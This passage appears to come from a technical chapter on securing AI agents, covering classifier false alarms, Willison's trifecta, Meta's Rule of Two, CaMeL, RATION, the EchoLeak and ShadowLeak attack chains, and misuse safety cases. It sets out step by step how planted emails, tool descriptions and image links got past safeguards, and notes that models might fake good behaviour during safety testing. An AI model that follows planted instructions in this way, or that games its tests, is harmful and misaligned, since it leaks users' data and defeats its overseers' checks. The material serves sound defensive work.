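This matches the measured 9.26 percent apart from rounding, so almost all of the figure reported for Fable 5.1 comes from Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, which had no handovers in this test, had a success rate of 0.3 percent.

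The stronger attacker produced the same pattern. Every successful attack was among the roughly 64 percent of requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached it worked. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

These results do not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that the classifier sent to Opus 4.8, because the classifier did not choose those attacks at random. To find out, a tester would have to run the same attacks with the handover turned off. Removing the handover would not have been enough to protect Fable 5 or Opus 5, because the stronger attacker also succeeded against those models directly.

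The handover did no visible harm on the Gray Swan benchmark, although Opus 4.8 answered about half of the coding attempts there. With Fable 5, attackers succeeded slightly less often after a handover, at 1.13 percent compared with 1.43 percent. A substitute model is a problem only for attacks that it resists less well than the main model does, so the owner has to test both routes against each kind of attack. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

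### Why most alarms are false

Adding filters that can each block a message also adds false alarms. Two filters that each flag 0.1 percent of harmless messages will together flag up to 0.2 percent. Even low rates can matter when attacks are rare compared with ordinary events, which is why Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor in the performance of an intrusion detection system.

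Let *b* be the share of events that are attacks, *D* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *F* its false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

*bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

Suppose one event in 100,000 is an attack, the detector catches every attack and *F* is 0.1 percent. Then 100,000 events will produce one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so only about 1 percent of alarms are real. Axelsson (2000) makes the same point with a 99 percent accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

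For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A higher detection rate would not help, since the detector in the example already catches everything.

If each of the mail assistant's 100,000 users receives 50 emails a day, the classifier scans 5 million emails daily. At the rates above, it would raise 50 real alarms and 5,000 false ones every day. Spending two minutes reviewing each alarm would occupy about 21 people full time. If the classifier blocked the emails automatically, each user would lose a legitimate email about once every 20 days on average.

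The owner could instead block an email only when two filters both flag it. If each has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and their false alarms are independent, only one harmless email in a million would trigger both, and about nine in ten alarms would be real. But false alarms coincide for the same reason that misses do. For example, both filters will probably flag a security team's email that quotes a planted instruction. If the two always flag the same harmless emails, requiring both to flag an email removes no false alarms. The rule also lets through every attack that either filter misses, which is up to 2 percent of attacks if each misses 1 percent.

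Cunningham and colleagues face this tradeoff in their two-stage design, which refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it. The first stage uses little compute and flags about 10 percent of traffic. It passes those exchanges to a more accurate classifier, because blocking them all would be intolerable. If the first stage catches nearly every attack, attacks are about ten times as common in what it passes on as in the original traffic, so a larger share of the second stage's alarms will be real. Any attack the first stage misses never reaches the second, so they set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming.

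## Limiting the harm when a defense fails

The mail assistant's classifier and its trained model will both miss some planted instructions, and a patient attacker may find one that gets past both. Designers can assume that an attacker will sometimes control the language model, and can use ordinary code to limit what the model can do when that happens. For example, a rule that the assistant may send mail only to people in the company directory takes a few lines of code, which a reviewer can check.

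David C argues for this approach by comparing a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because prompt injection has no fix like SQL's parameterized queries. In the worst case, an attacker can do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. David C relays a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails an executive cannot open the executive's files, so a model that has just read the email should not be able to open them either. If an owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

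*The Economist* proposed a different remedy in September 2025. It wanted AI engineers to think like Victorian engineers, who built in spare strength because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison (2025) objected that if even 1 percent of attacks can get through, attackers will find them. A bridge differs because nobody aims its load at the weakest girder. Willison proposes instead to remove something that the attack needs.

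### Taking away one of three capabilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove, but an agent can leak data in many ways, including by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

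The trifecta concerns theft, and an attacker who wants the assistant to delete an invoice doesn't need to get any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such actions too. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
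- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary mail assistant in three ways. Without A, the assistant reads only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends. This fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account. Without B, it cannot access sensitive data, which would make an executive's assistant nearly useless. Without C, it sends new emails either only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This third version is the most practical here. The persistent attacker's 200 emails might still hijack the model, but the model could not send the merger draft to an outside address on its own.

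Meta also lets an agent switch between configurations during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol shows why the timing matters. If an agent reads an email, opens a secret file and only then gives up its Send tool, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is gone. If the agent gives up the tool after reading the email but before opening the file, the instruction can still make it send anything private that was already in its memory. Meta's order is therefore safe only if the agent holds nothing private while it browses.

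Dongol gives a computer-checked proof of a general version. Suppose the software revokes every tool that planted text could cause the agent to call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores those tools. The attacker can then learn from the agent's messages only what the agent's normal task could also have disclosed. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, and that secrets don't affect when the model follows planted instructions. If Send is among the revoked tools, the agent can no longer reply to an email after reading it. Dongol points out that software that refused every call would also satisfy the definition of security, so an owner has to test usefulness separately.

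### Six patterns for building agents

Some designs let an agent keep its tools but limit what untrusted text can influence. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so each design limits the tasks an agent can do in order to make it more secure.

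| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
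| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text; a second model, without tools, reads that text | Change what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the second model | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the choice of action, but not the wording of the answer |

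Suppose a user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to send today's schedule to John Doe, the user's boss. The model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar invitation cannot add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan came from the user's request. But the attacker can rewrite the body of the email.

### One email's path through CaMeL

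Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in 2025. It uses the code-then-execute pattern and also tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this fixes a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, the planning model never sees the attacker's text, but the second model may still return a false value, such as the wrong email address.

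Suppose the executive tells the mail assistant, "Send Bob the merger draft. His address is in the last email I received." The last email is from the persistent attacker. Its hidden text contains a false address for Bob and an instruction to forward the whole inbox.

1. The planning model reads only the executive's request. It writes a short program to fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, fetch the draft and send it to that address.
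2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a tag recording that the text came from an outside sender.
3. The second model reads the email and looks for Bob's address. It has no tools, so the instruction to forward the inbox has no effect. But the hidden text fools the model into returning the false address.
4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model. Because the address came from the email, it gets the same tag.
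5. The interpreter fetches the draft, then checks the rule for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. The address came from a stranger and is not among the executive's known contacts, so the interpreter stops and asks the executive to approve it.

The dual-LLM pattern alone would have sent the draft to the attacker. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, CaMeL's tags can also list who may read a value, so the interpreter could refuse to send the draft to anyone outside the deal team. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such systems, that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that the system's checks accept as trusted.

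### Approvals and permitted actions

In the last step, the decision returns to the executive, who may approve an address that looks like Bob's. CaMeL's developers acknowledge user fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for approval start agreeing to every request. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Human approval is thus another defense that fails some of the time, probably more often as requests increase.

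Approval protects more if it covers an exact action. Dongol imagines a user, Alice, who approves a reply. If her approval unlocks the Send tool for one message, a planted instruction can trigger the tool first and send private data, and her reply never goes out. Approving the exact message prevents this because the tool can send nothing else.

The software that handles approvals can also have ordinary flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found one in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, the assistant would then read private data with no visible sign.

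None of these checks ensures that a permitted action has the right content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that replies to an email from an attacker. The recipient is correct and the user has read the draft, but planted text has made the model encode confidential information in invisible characters. Planted text could also make the assistant email a colleague and ask them to approve a risky request or ignore a security alert. A rule that lets the assistant email only colleagues without review stops data from leaving the company, but it does not stop that message.

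Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) fixes such an agent's plan in advance, but an attacker can still put a fake cookie banner on a page. The paper adds a check that uses two models to detect such fakes. The check misses some attacks, and broadening it would block more legitimate pages. Part of the protection therefore still depends on a learned detector.

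CaMeL's guarantees can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first coordinated the others, the second searched a database of job applicants and the third sent messages. When a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary, the coordinator put text from the database into its request to the third agent. The text included a planted command to email the data to an outsider, and the third agent followed it because it treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues then built a version that passes untrusted values through a separate channel. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with the new version.

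### What the restrictions cost

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness, testing it on four collections of agent tasks alongside the paper's own system, also called RATION. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it, and how often attacks succeeded.

| Test | Tasks completed: no defense | CaMeL | RATION | Attacks succeeded: no defense | CaMeL | RATION |
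|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 86.0% | 42.5% | 83.6% | 62.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| ASB | 77.8% | 44.8% | 80.0% | 46.8% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| DTap | 80.7% | 68.7% | 80.4% | 38.7% | 28.4% | 16.5% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) found an even larger drop in task completion with its own adaptation of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

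CaMeL limits an agent's usefulness more when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. With CaMeL, the agent completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, which require it to adjust its plan along the way. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style design on summarizing web pages, where the plan is the same whatever the page contains. It reports useful summaries in nine of ten runs on clean pages, and no successful attacks.

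Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected an email assistant to lose little usefulness under these patterns, because outside emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. That is plausible for a request to notify regular collaborators about a vacation, but less so for "deal with whatever the lawyers are asking for", where the plan depends on the lawyers' email. Current models may lose less usefulness than the tests measured, because Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older model, for every test except DTap, and CaMeL needs a model that can write a good program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models became more capable.

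### RATION's limits on accumulated risk

RATION, which researchers at the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University presented in October 2026, lets an agent change its plan but limits the actions it can take. A credential usually gives an agent more access than a task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorized. Du and colleagues add that actions that are each permitted can together cause harm. For example, if an agent is allowed to restart a service, a planted log entry could make it do so repeatedly and keep the service offline.

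Before each task, a language model reads the user's trusted request and writes a policy with two parts. The explicit part contains limits the user stated, such as who may receive an email, how much the agent may spend on one transfer, or how many messages it may send. The implicit part, based on records of similar tasks, lists the tools those tasks used and sets thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of the earlier runs.

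Ordinary code checks every tool call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. With a threshold of ten calls, an agent that persists can make 15 calls before the next interruption and 22 before the one after that. The thresholds therefore slow a hijacked agent down but don't set a firm limit.

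RATION measures risk by counting activity, without estimating harm. An email containing the merger draft counts the same as one about lunch, and the persistent attacker needs only one email. To stop that email, RATION would need an explicit limit on recipients, which it can set only if the executive's request implies one. It also would not detect the pattern in the mass mailer's 100,000 emails, because it counts activity within each task, not across users.

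The firm rules accounted for most of the protection in the tests. On AgentDyn, the explicit limits reduced successful attacks from 53.7 to 9.1 percent. The list of tools lowered the rate to 5.9 percent, and the thresholds to 1.4 percent. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks. RATION did help in a test without an attacker, where a requested web page was missing. Undefended agents went on to do something unsafe, such as probing other parts of the site, in 10 of 12 runs, while agents with RATION did so in none.

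Du and colleagues also attacked RATION on DTap's telecom tasks, where fixed attacks had succeeded 6.4 percent of the time. Their programs used knowledge of how RATION worked and could run the agent up to 200 times per task, improving the attack after each run. One program, PAIR, succeeded on 12.0 percent of the tasks, and a search program like the one Nasr and colleagues used succeeded on 15.7 percent.

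All of these attacks succeeded by changing the tool descriptions an agent reads. In one case, a user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false rule to the billing tool's description that amounts should be rounded up to the next $10. The agent called the right tool for the right customer, received the figure $75.89 and told the user $80. This broke none of RATION's rules, because RATION checks tool calls and not what the agent tells the user.

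Du and colleagues had assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy. When they restored the original descriptions before each run and let both programs adapt again, each succeeded on only 1.2 percent of the tasks. An owner can protect descriptions the same way by keeping an approved copy. This matters most when users install tools from many suppliers. CaMeL's planning model also trusts tool descriptions, which may be one reason so many DTap attacks against CaMeL succeeded.

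The 1.2 percent figure is good evidence for the telecom tasks, but RATION did unusually well on those from the start. Even with RATION in place, fixed attacks succeeded on 35.3 percent of DTap's coding tasks and 39.4 percent of its medical tasks. An attacker with 200 runs could presumably do better on those tasks.

### Which rule would have stopped EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past one safeguard after another.

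1. The attacker worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human reader, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections did not flag it.
2. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal files. The hidden instructions told it to put sensitive data into a web address in its answer. Copilot's software normally removed outside links, but it missed a format that puts the address at the end of the text.
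3. The attacker made the link an image, which the user's screen would load automatically. Loading it would send the data without a click.
4. The user's software accepted images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address someone gave it, so the attacker sent the request through that service.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

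Only the first of these safeguards was a learned component. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary code, and both had gaps. Replacing a learned defense with code helps only if the code covers every route, but developers can close a gap in code for good once they know about it.

A reviewer applying Willison's trifecta would have spotted the danger if they had counted displaying an answer as a way to send data. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a reviewer who looked only at its tools might have found private data and untrusted content but no way to send the data out. Microsoft had tried to prevent displayed answers from sending data but missed two ways they still could.

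A more reliable remedy, based on Meta's rule, is to keep outside emails away from Copilot whenever it works with internal files. The attack would then have failed at the second step, regardless of how the screen handled images. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches included options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. However, a user who relies on such a restriction can't ask Copilot to compare a customer's email with an internal contract.

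Plan-then-execute would probably not have helped, because the attack needed only planned actions. Copilot searched the user's data and wrote an answer, as the user had asked. RATION would have missed it for the same reason. CaMeL could have blocked it, but only if its rules treated loading an image as sending data to whoever runs the image's site. Dongol's proofs make this condition explicit by assuming that showing a reply has no effect an attacker can see, "such as loading an image".

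The simplest way to stop the Copilot attack would have been to display Copilot's answers without loading anything from the web. That would not have stopped ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The attacker hid an instruction in an email for the agent to find sensitive data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, not through the user's screen, so OpenAI would have had to limit which addresses the agent could visit after reading the inbox.

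## Building the assurance argument

By now the owner of the mail assistant may have attack success rates from a red team, a forecast for repeated attempts and a list of actions that ordinary code forbids. The owner can use this evidence in an assurance case to help decide whether to switch the assistant on. An assurance case, which writers on AI usually call a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated setting. Its author breaks one broad claim into narrower claims that together imply it, and continues until each can be supported by a test result, a proof, a document or an expert's judgment.

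For the program that copies a user's name, the top claim could be "no name can overflow the reserved memory", and the evidence is one line of code. The claim needs no time limit or description of the attacker. A similar claim about the mail assistant, "the defenses stop planted instructions", would be false because those defenses sometimes fail. A claim that can be true of such defenses takes the form "expected harm stays below a stated level, against stated attackers, for a stated period, while stated conditions last".

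The owner might claim that from January to March, planted emails from the persistent attacker and the mass mailer will cost users less than $50,000 on average. The claim applies only while the model, the classifier and the tools stay the same and nobody finds an attack that works more than one time in 1,000. One stolen password would not refute it, but it would lapse if the developer replaced the model in February, even without an attack. The claim needs a time limit and conditions because a test covers only the system and the attackers as they were when it was run.

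### From red-team hours to an effort curve

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a full argument of this kind for a hypothetical developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. The developer cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so the argument has to rest on the safeguards: refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks and daily patching.

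Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Each red teamer's result is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

The curve shows more than a success rate would. Suppose the set has 20 requests. One red teamer fulfills none for 60 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfills all 20 in an afternoon. Another fulfills one request every five hours. Both finish within 100 hours, but only the first has a method that a novice could copy. The developer combines the red teamers' curves and extrapolates them to estimate how much time attackers would need for any number of requests.

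Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately, because red teamers who were banned during the test would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. The developer instead tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A different team sets the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that a red team cannot use. If opening a new account takes 20 hours, and a red teamer who worked for 30 hours would have lost two accounts, the developer records 70 hours.

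The test must also account for the time between patches. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, because they spend the rest of the day on other work, so a jailbreak found on Monday might yield three answers before the next patch. A red teamer could use the same jailbreak on the whole set of requests within an hour. The developer therefore patches the system during the test every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If red teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can also create variations of each one and give them to different red teamers to test patching more often.

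Adding up these hours assumes that attackers do all the work themselves. Someone who buys a working jailbreak and a verified account skips most of it, so Clymer and colleagues let the red team search black markets and buy what a novice could afford.

### From effort to expected harm

The developer still has to work out whether the extra hours would put attackers off. For this, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is

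*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The uplift is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all.

The safeguards enter this formula by delaying the attacker. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days on the unprotected model. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time *E*(*r*), which comes from the red team's curves. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later:

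*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

As an invented example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each success does $1 billion of damage, and every month of requests requires another two months of evasion.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Chance of success: no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
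| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected damage per year | | $15 million | $228 million | $30 million |

With the safeguards, an attacker needs three months to make the progress they would make in one month without them. The assistant adds an expected $213 million of damage a year without the safeguards and $15 million with them. If the developer's limit is $20 million a year, the claim holds.

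Now suppose that 10 percent of attackers, instead of 5 percent, persist for nine months, and 65 percent give up after one month. The protected assistant then adds $25 million, and the claim fails. No red-team test could detect this difference, because it concerns the attackers' patience and not the strength of the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but hold that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, but more people might try, or keep trying for longer, if an assistant makes success more likely. A developer can allow for this by choosing high values for *a* and for the attackers' patience. However, Clymer and colleagues also warn that an overly cautious evaluation may "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

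### Why the claim looks one month ahead

The hypothetical developer tests the assistant before release and withholds it if the estimated risk is above the limit. The red team keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is likely to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case to check whether a month is short enough. Attempts begin at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need weeks or months to use the help they get. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit.

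The month and the simulation's parameters are placeholders, but the argument still shows that the grace period works only for harms that take an attacker a long time. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem, and most prompt injections are fast. A planted email that steals a password does its damage in minutes, so the mail assistant's owner would have to rely more on limiting what the assistant can do.

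### The claim tree and its weak points

The complete argument has 11 claims at the ends of its branches. Three of them look especially weak.

- The assistant does not raise the risk above the limit.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along the route that the developer studied.
  - With the safeguards and policies in place, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
    - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month.
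    - The evaluations give a cautious forecast for the next month.
      - The main test is cautious.
        - The requests represent what attackers would ask. (Weak)
        - The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.
        - The red teamers are more capable on average than novice attackers, with equal resources and good incentives. (Weak)
        - The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
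      - The separate measurement of bans is cautious.
      - The uplift model does not understate the current risk. (Weak)
      - The simulation does not understate how fast the risk would rise if the safeguards collapsed.
    - The current forecast is below the limit.
  - The safeguards stay in place.

The choice of requests rests only on expert judgment. If the experts leave out a step that attackers need help with, and the classifiers do not recognize questions about it, the curves will not show the gap. The problem grows with the number of routes to harm. For malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to harmless work, on the theory that someone who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with the rest.

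To show that its red team is skilled and motivated, the developer can point to the team's credentials, large bonuses for success and the absence of company shares that would make a failed attack profitable. But a novice only has to find a jailbreak that someone more capable has made, and far more people look for jailbreaks after release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk assessment Anthropic published in August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was struck that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks of the classifiers than Anthropic's other channels, and thought even the institute was probably nowhere near the upper limit. An effort curve from a weaker team would have made the safeguards look stronger than they are.

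The uplift model depends on experts' guesses about how many people will try, how long they will persist, how often they would succeed without AI and how much damage they would do. Few past cases are available to check these guesses. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

The claim that a model behaves in tests as it does in use also needs new support for every model. Clymer and colleagues support it partly with a judgment about the language models of early 2025, which did not appear able to fake good behavior reliably enough to get through safety testing.

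### What developers have published

Clymer and colleagues follow five steps that the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* had recommended a few months earlier. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering. It then lists the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time. Next it gathers evidence, partly through outsiders, and plans regular reassessments. Finally it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably shows its reasoning to others. The principles are meant to fit any threat and do not specify how to calculate what is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues add a method that uses a numerical limit and the uplift model.

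No developer seems to have produced a complete case of this kind so far. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) has much of the same structure. It appeared in the same month as the hypothetical case and defends the safeguards Anthropic had built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic declined to set a numerical target because it did not think such a figure could be based on solid real-world statistics. Instead, it committed to identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting "significant obstacles" in them.

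The central argument is that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and so would need a jailbreak that works on most questions without making the answers much worse. Anthropic expected such a jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in five to ten.

How much protection this gives depends on how attackers work. If each answer leads to laboratory work that raises the next question, an attacker who needs help on 40 separate days would wait roughly 200 to 400 days to get it. If attackers can save up their questions, they can ask several dozen in one day. Anthropic acknowledges that it is not confident about how much a short period of access could help, and that its assurance is weaker if such access is enough.

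The report also illustrates how hard it is to show that deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones. In a public challenge, only four of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on a first question went on to answer all eight, after an estimated 50 hours of work on average. But the challenge used an earlier system, and the classifiers in production were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests. To address this difference, Anthropic replayed attacks that had worked in an early bounty program. The new system blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. Replaying old attacks, however, gives only weak evidence of how well a system would resist attackers who adapt to it.

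AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares four companies' published safeguards against biological misuse. It says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic provide a reasonable outline and decent evidence, though "not a full valid safety case", and that Google DeepMind and xAI provide far less information.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Six months later it corrected that rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains why. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant for internal use disabled both the blocking classifiers and the logging for conversations from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they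 produced around 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate red-teaming, and a sample of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist.

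In the hypothetical case, the claim that the safeguards stay in place rests on company policy and on the observation that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. In the real case, no outsider removed the safeguards. A red team attacking the public product would have produced the same effort curves with or without the gap in the safeguards. Mowshowitz would now suspect that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have found a route around them instead of a jailbreak.

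### Recording doubts

A developer can look for such gaps systematically. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method described by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to an argument that an AI model cannot give meaningful help with cyberattacks.

The method makes doubts part of the case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument, might be wrong. "Some conversations do not pass through the classifiers" is a defeater for the claim that the safeguards stay in place. To investigate it, the developer could list every route to the model and test each one with a request that the classifiers should block. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Some doubts will always remain, such as whether the experts have misjudged the attackers'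 patience, and somebody has to decide whether these residual doubts are acceptable.

Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders with the explicit goal of finding flaws in the argument. The evaluator METR did this for a different part of Anthropic's February assessment, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that the assessment does not adequately support that rating. For the August assessment, Anthropic also gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to look for misrepresentations and omissions. The Next Web reports that the model's response mentioned its own conflict of interest, and that Anthropic published the model's criticism that one section was more reassuring than the full record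 supported.

### How confidence shrinks

A claim about expected harm already contains probabilities. Confidence is the additional probability that the argument for the claim is right. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the 95 percent reliability of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have come true 19 times out of 20.

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate confidence in a top claim from confidence in the claims below it. The first is to multiply the probabilities of the lower claims, which works if the top claim needs all of them and they are independent. The second is to add up the doubts about the lower claims and subtract the total from 100 percent, which gives a safe lower limit even if the claims depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a fragment with seven components. To reach 95 percent confidence overall, they needed about 99.3 percent in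 each component, which leaves seven doubts of 0.7 percent, or 4.9 percent in total.

With 95 percent confidence in each of seven components, multiplying the confidences gives 70 percent overall, and adding up the doubts leaves 65 percent. For the 11 claims in the tree above, the results would be 57 and 45 percent. Reaching 95 percent overall would require about 99.5 percent confidence in each claim, and nobody could seriously be that sure of a guess about how long terrorists persist.

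Even 95 percent may not be enough. Return to the invented assistant, which adds $15 million of expected damage a year if its safeguards work as the developer believes and $213 million if they do nothing. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the safeguards are useless. The expected addition is then

0.95 × $15 million + 0.05 × $213 million ≈ $25 million,

which is above the $20 million limit. A developer who claims that expected harm is below a limit therefore has to count the harm that would follow if the argument were mistaken.

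Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require. One possibility is to support a claim with two different arguments, each sufficient on its own. If each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. But the arguments, like layered defenses, may fail together, for instance because the same experts supplied the assumptions for both.

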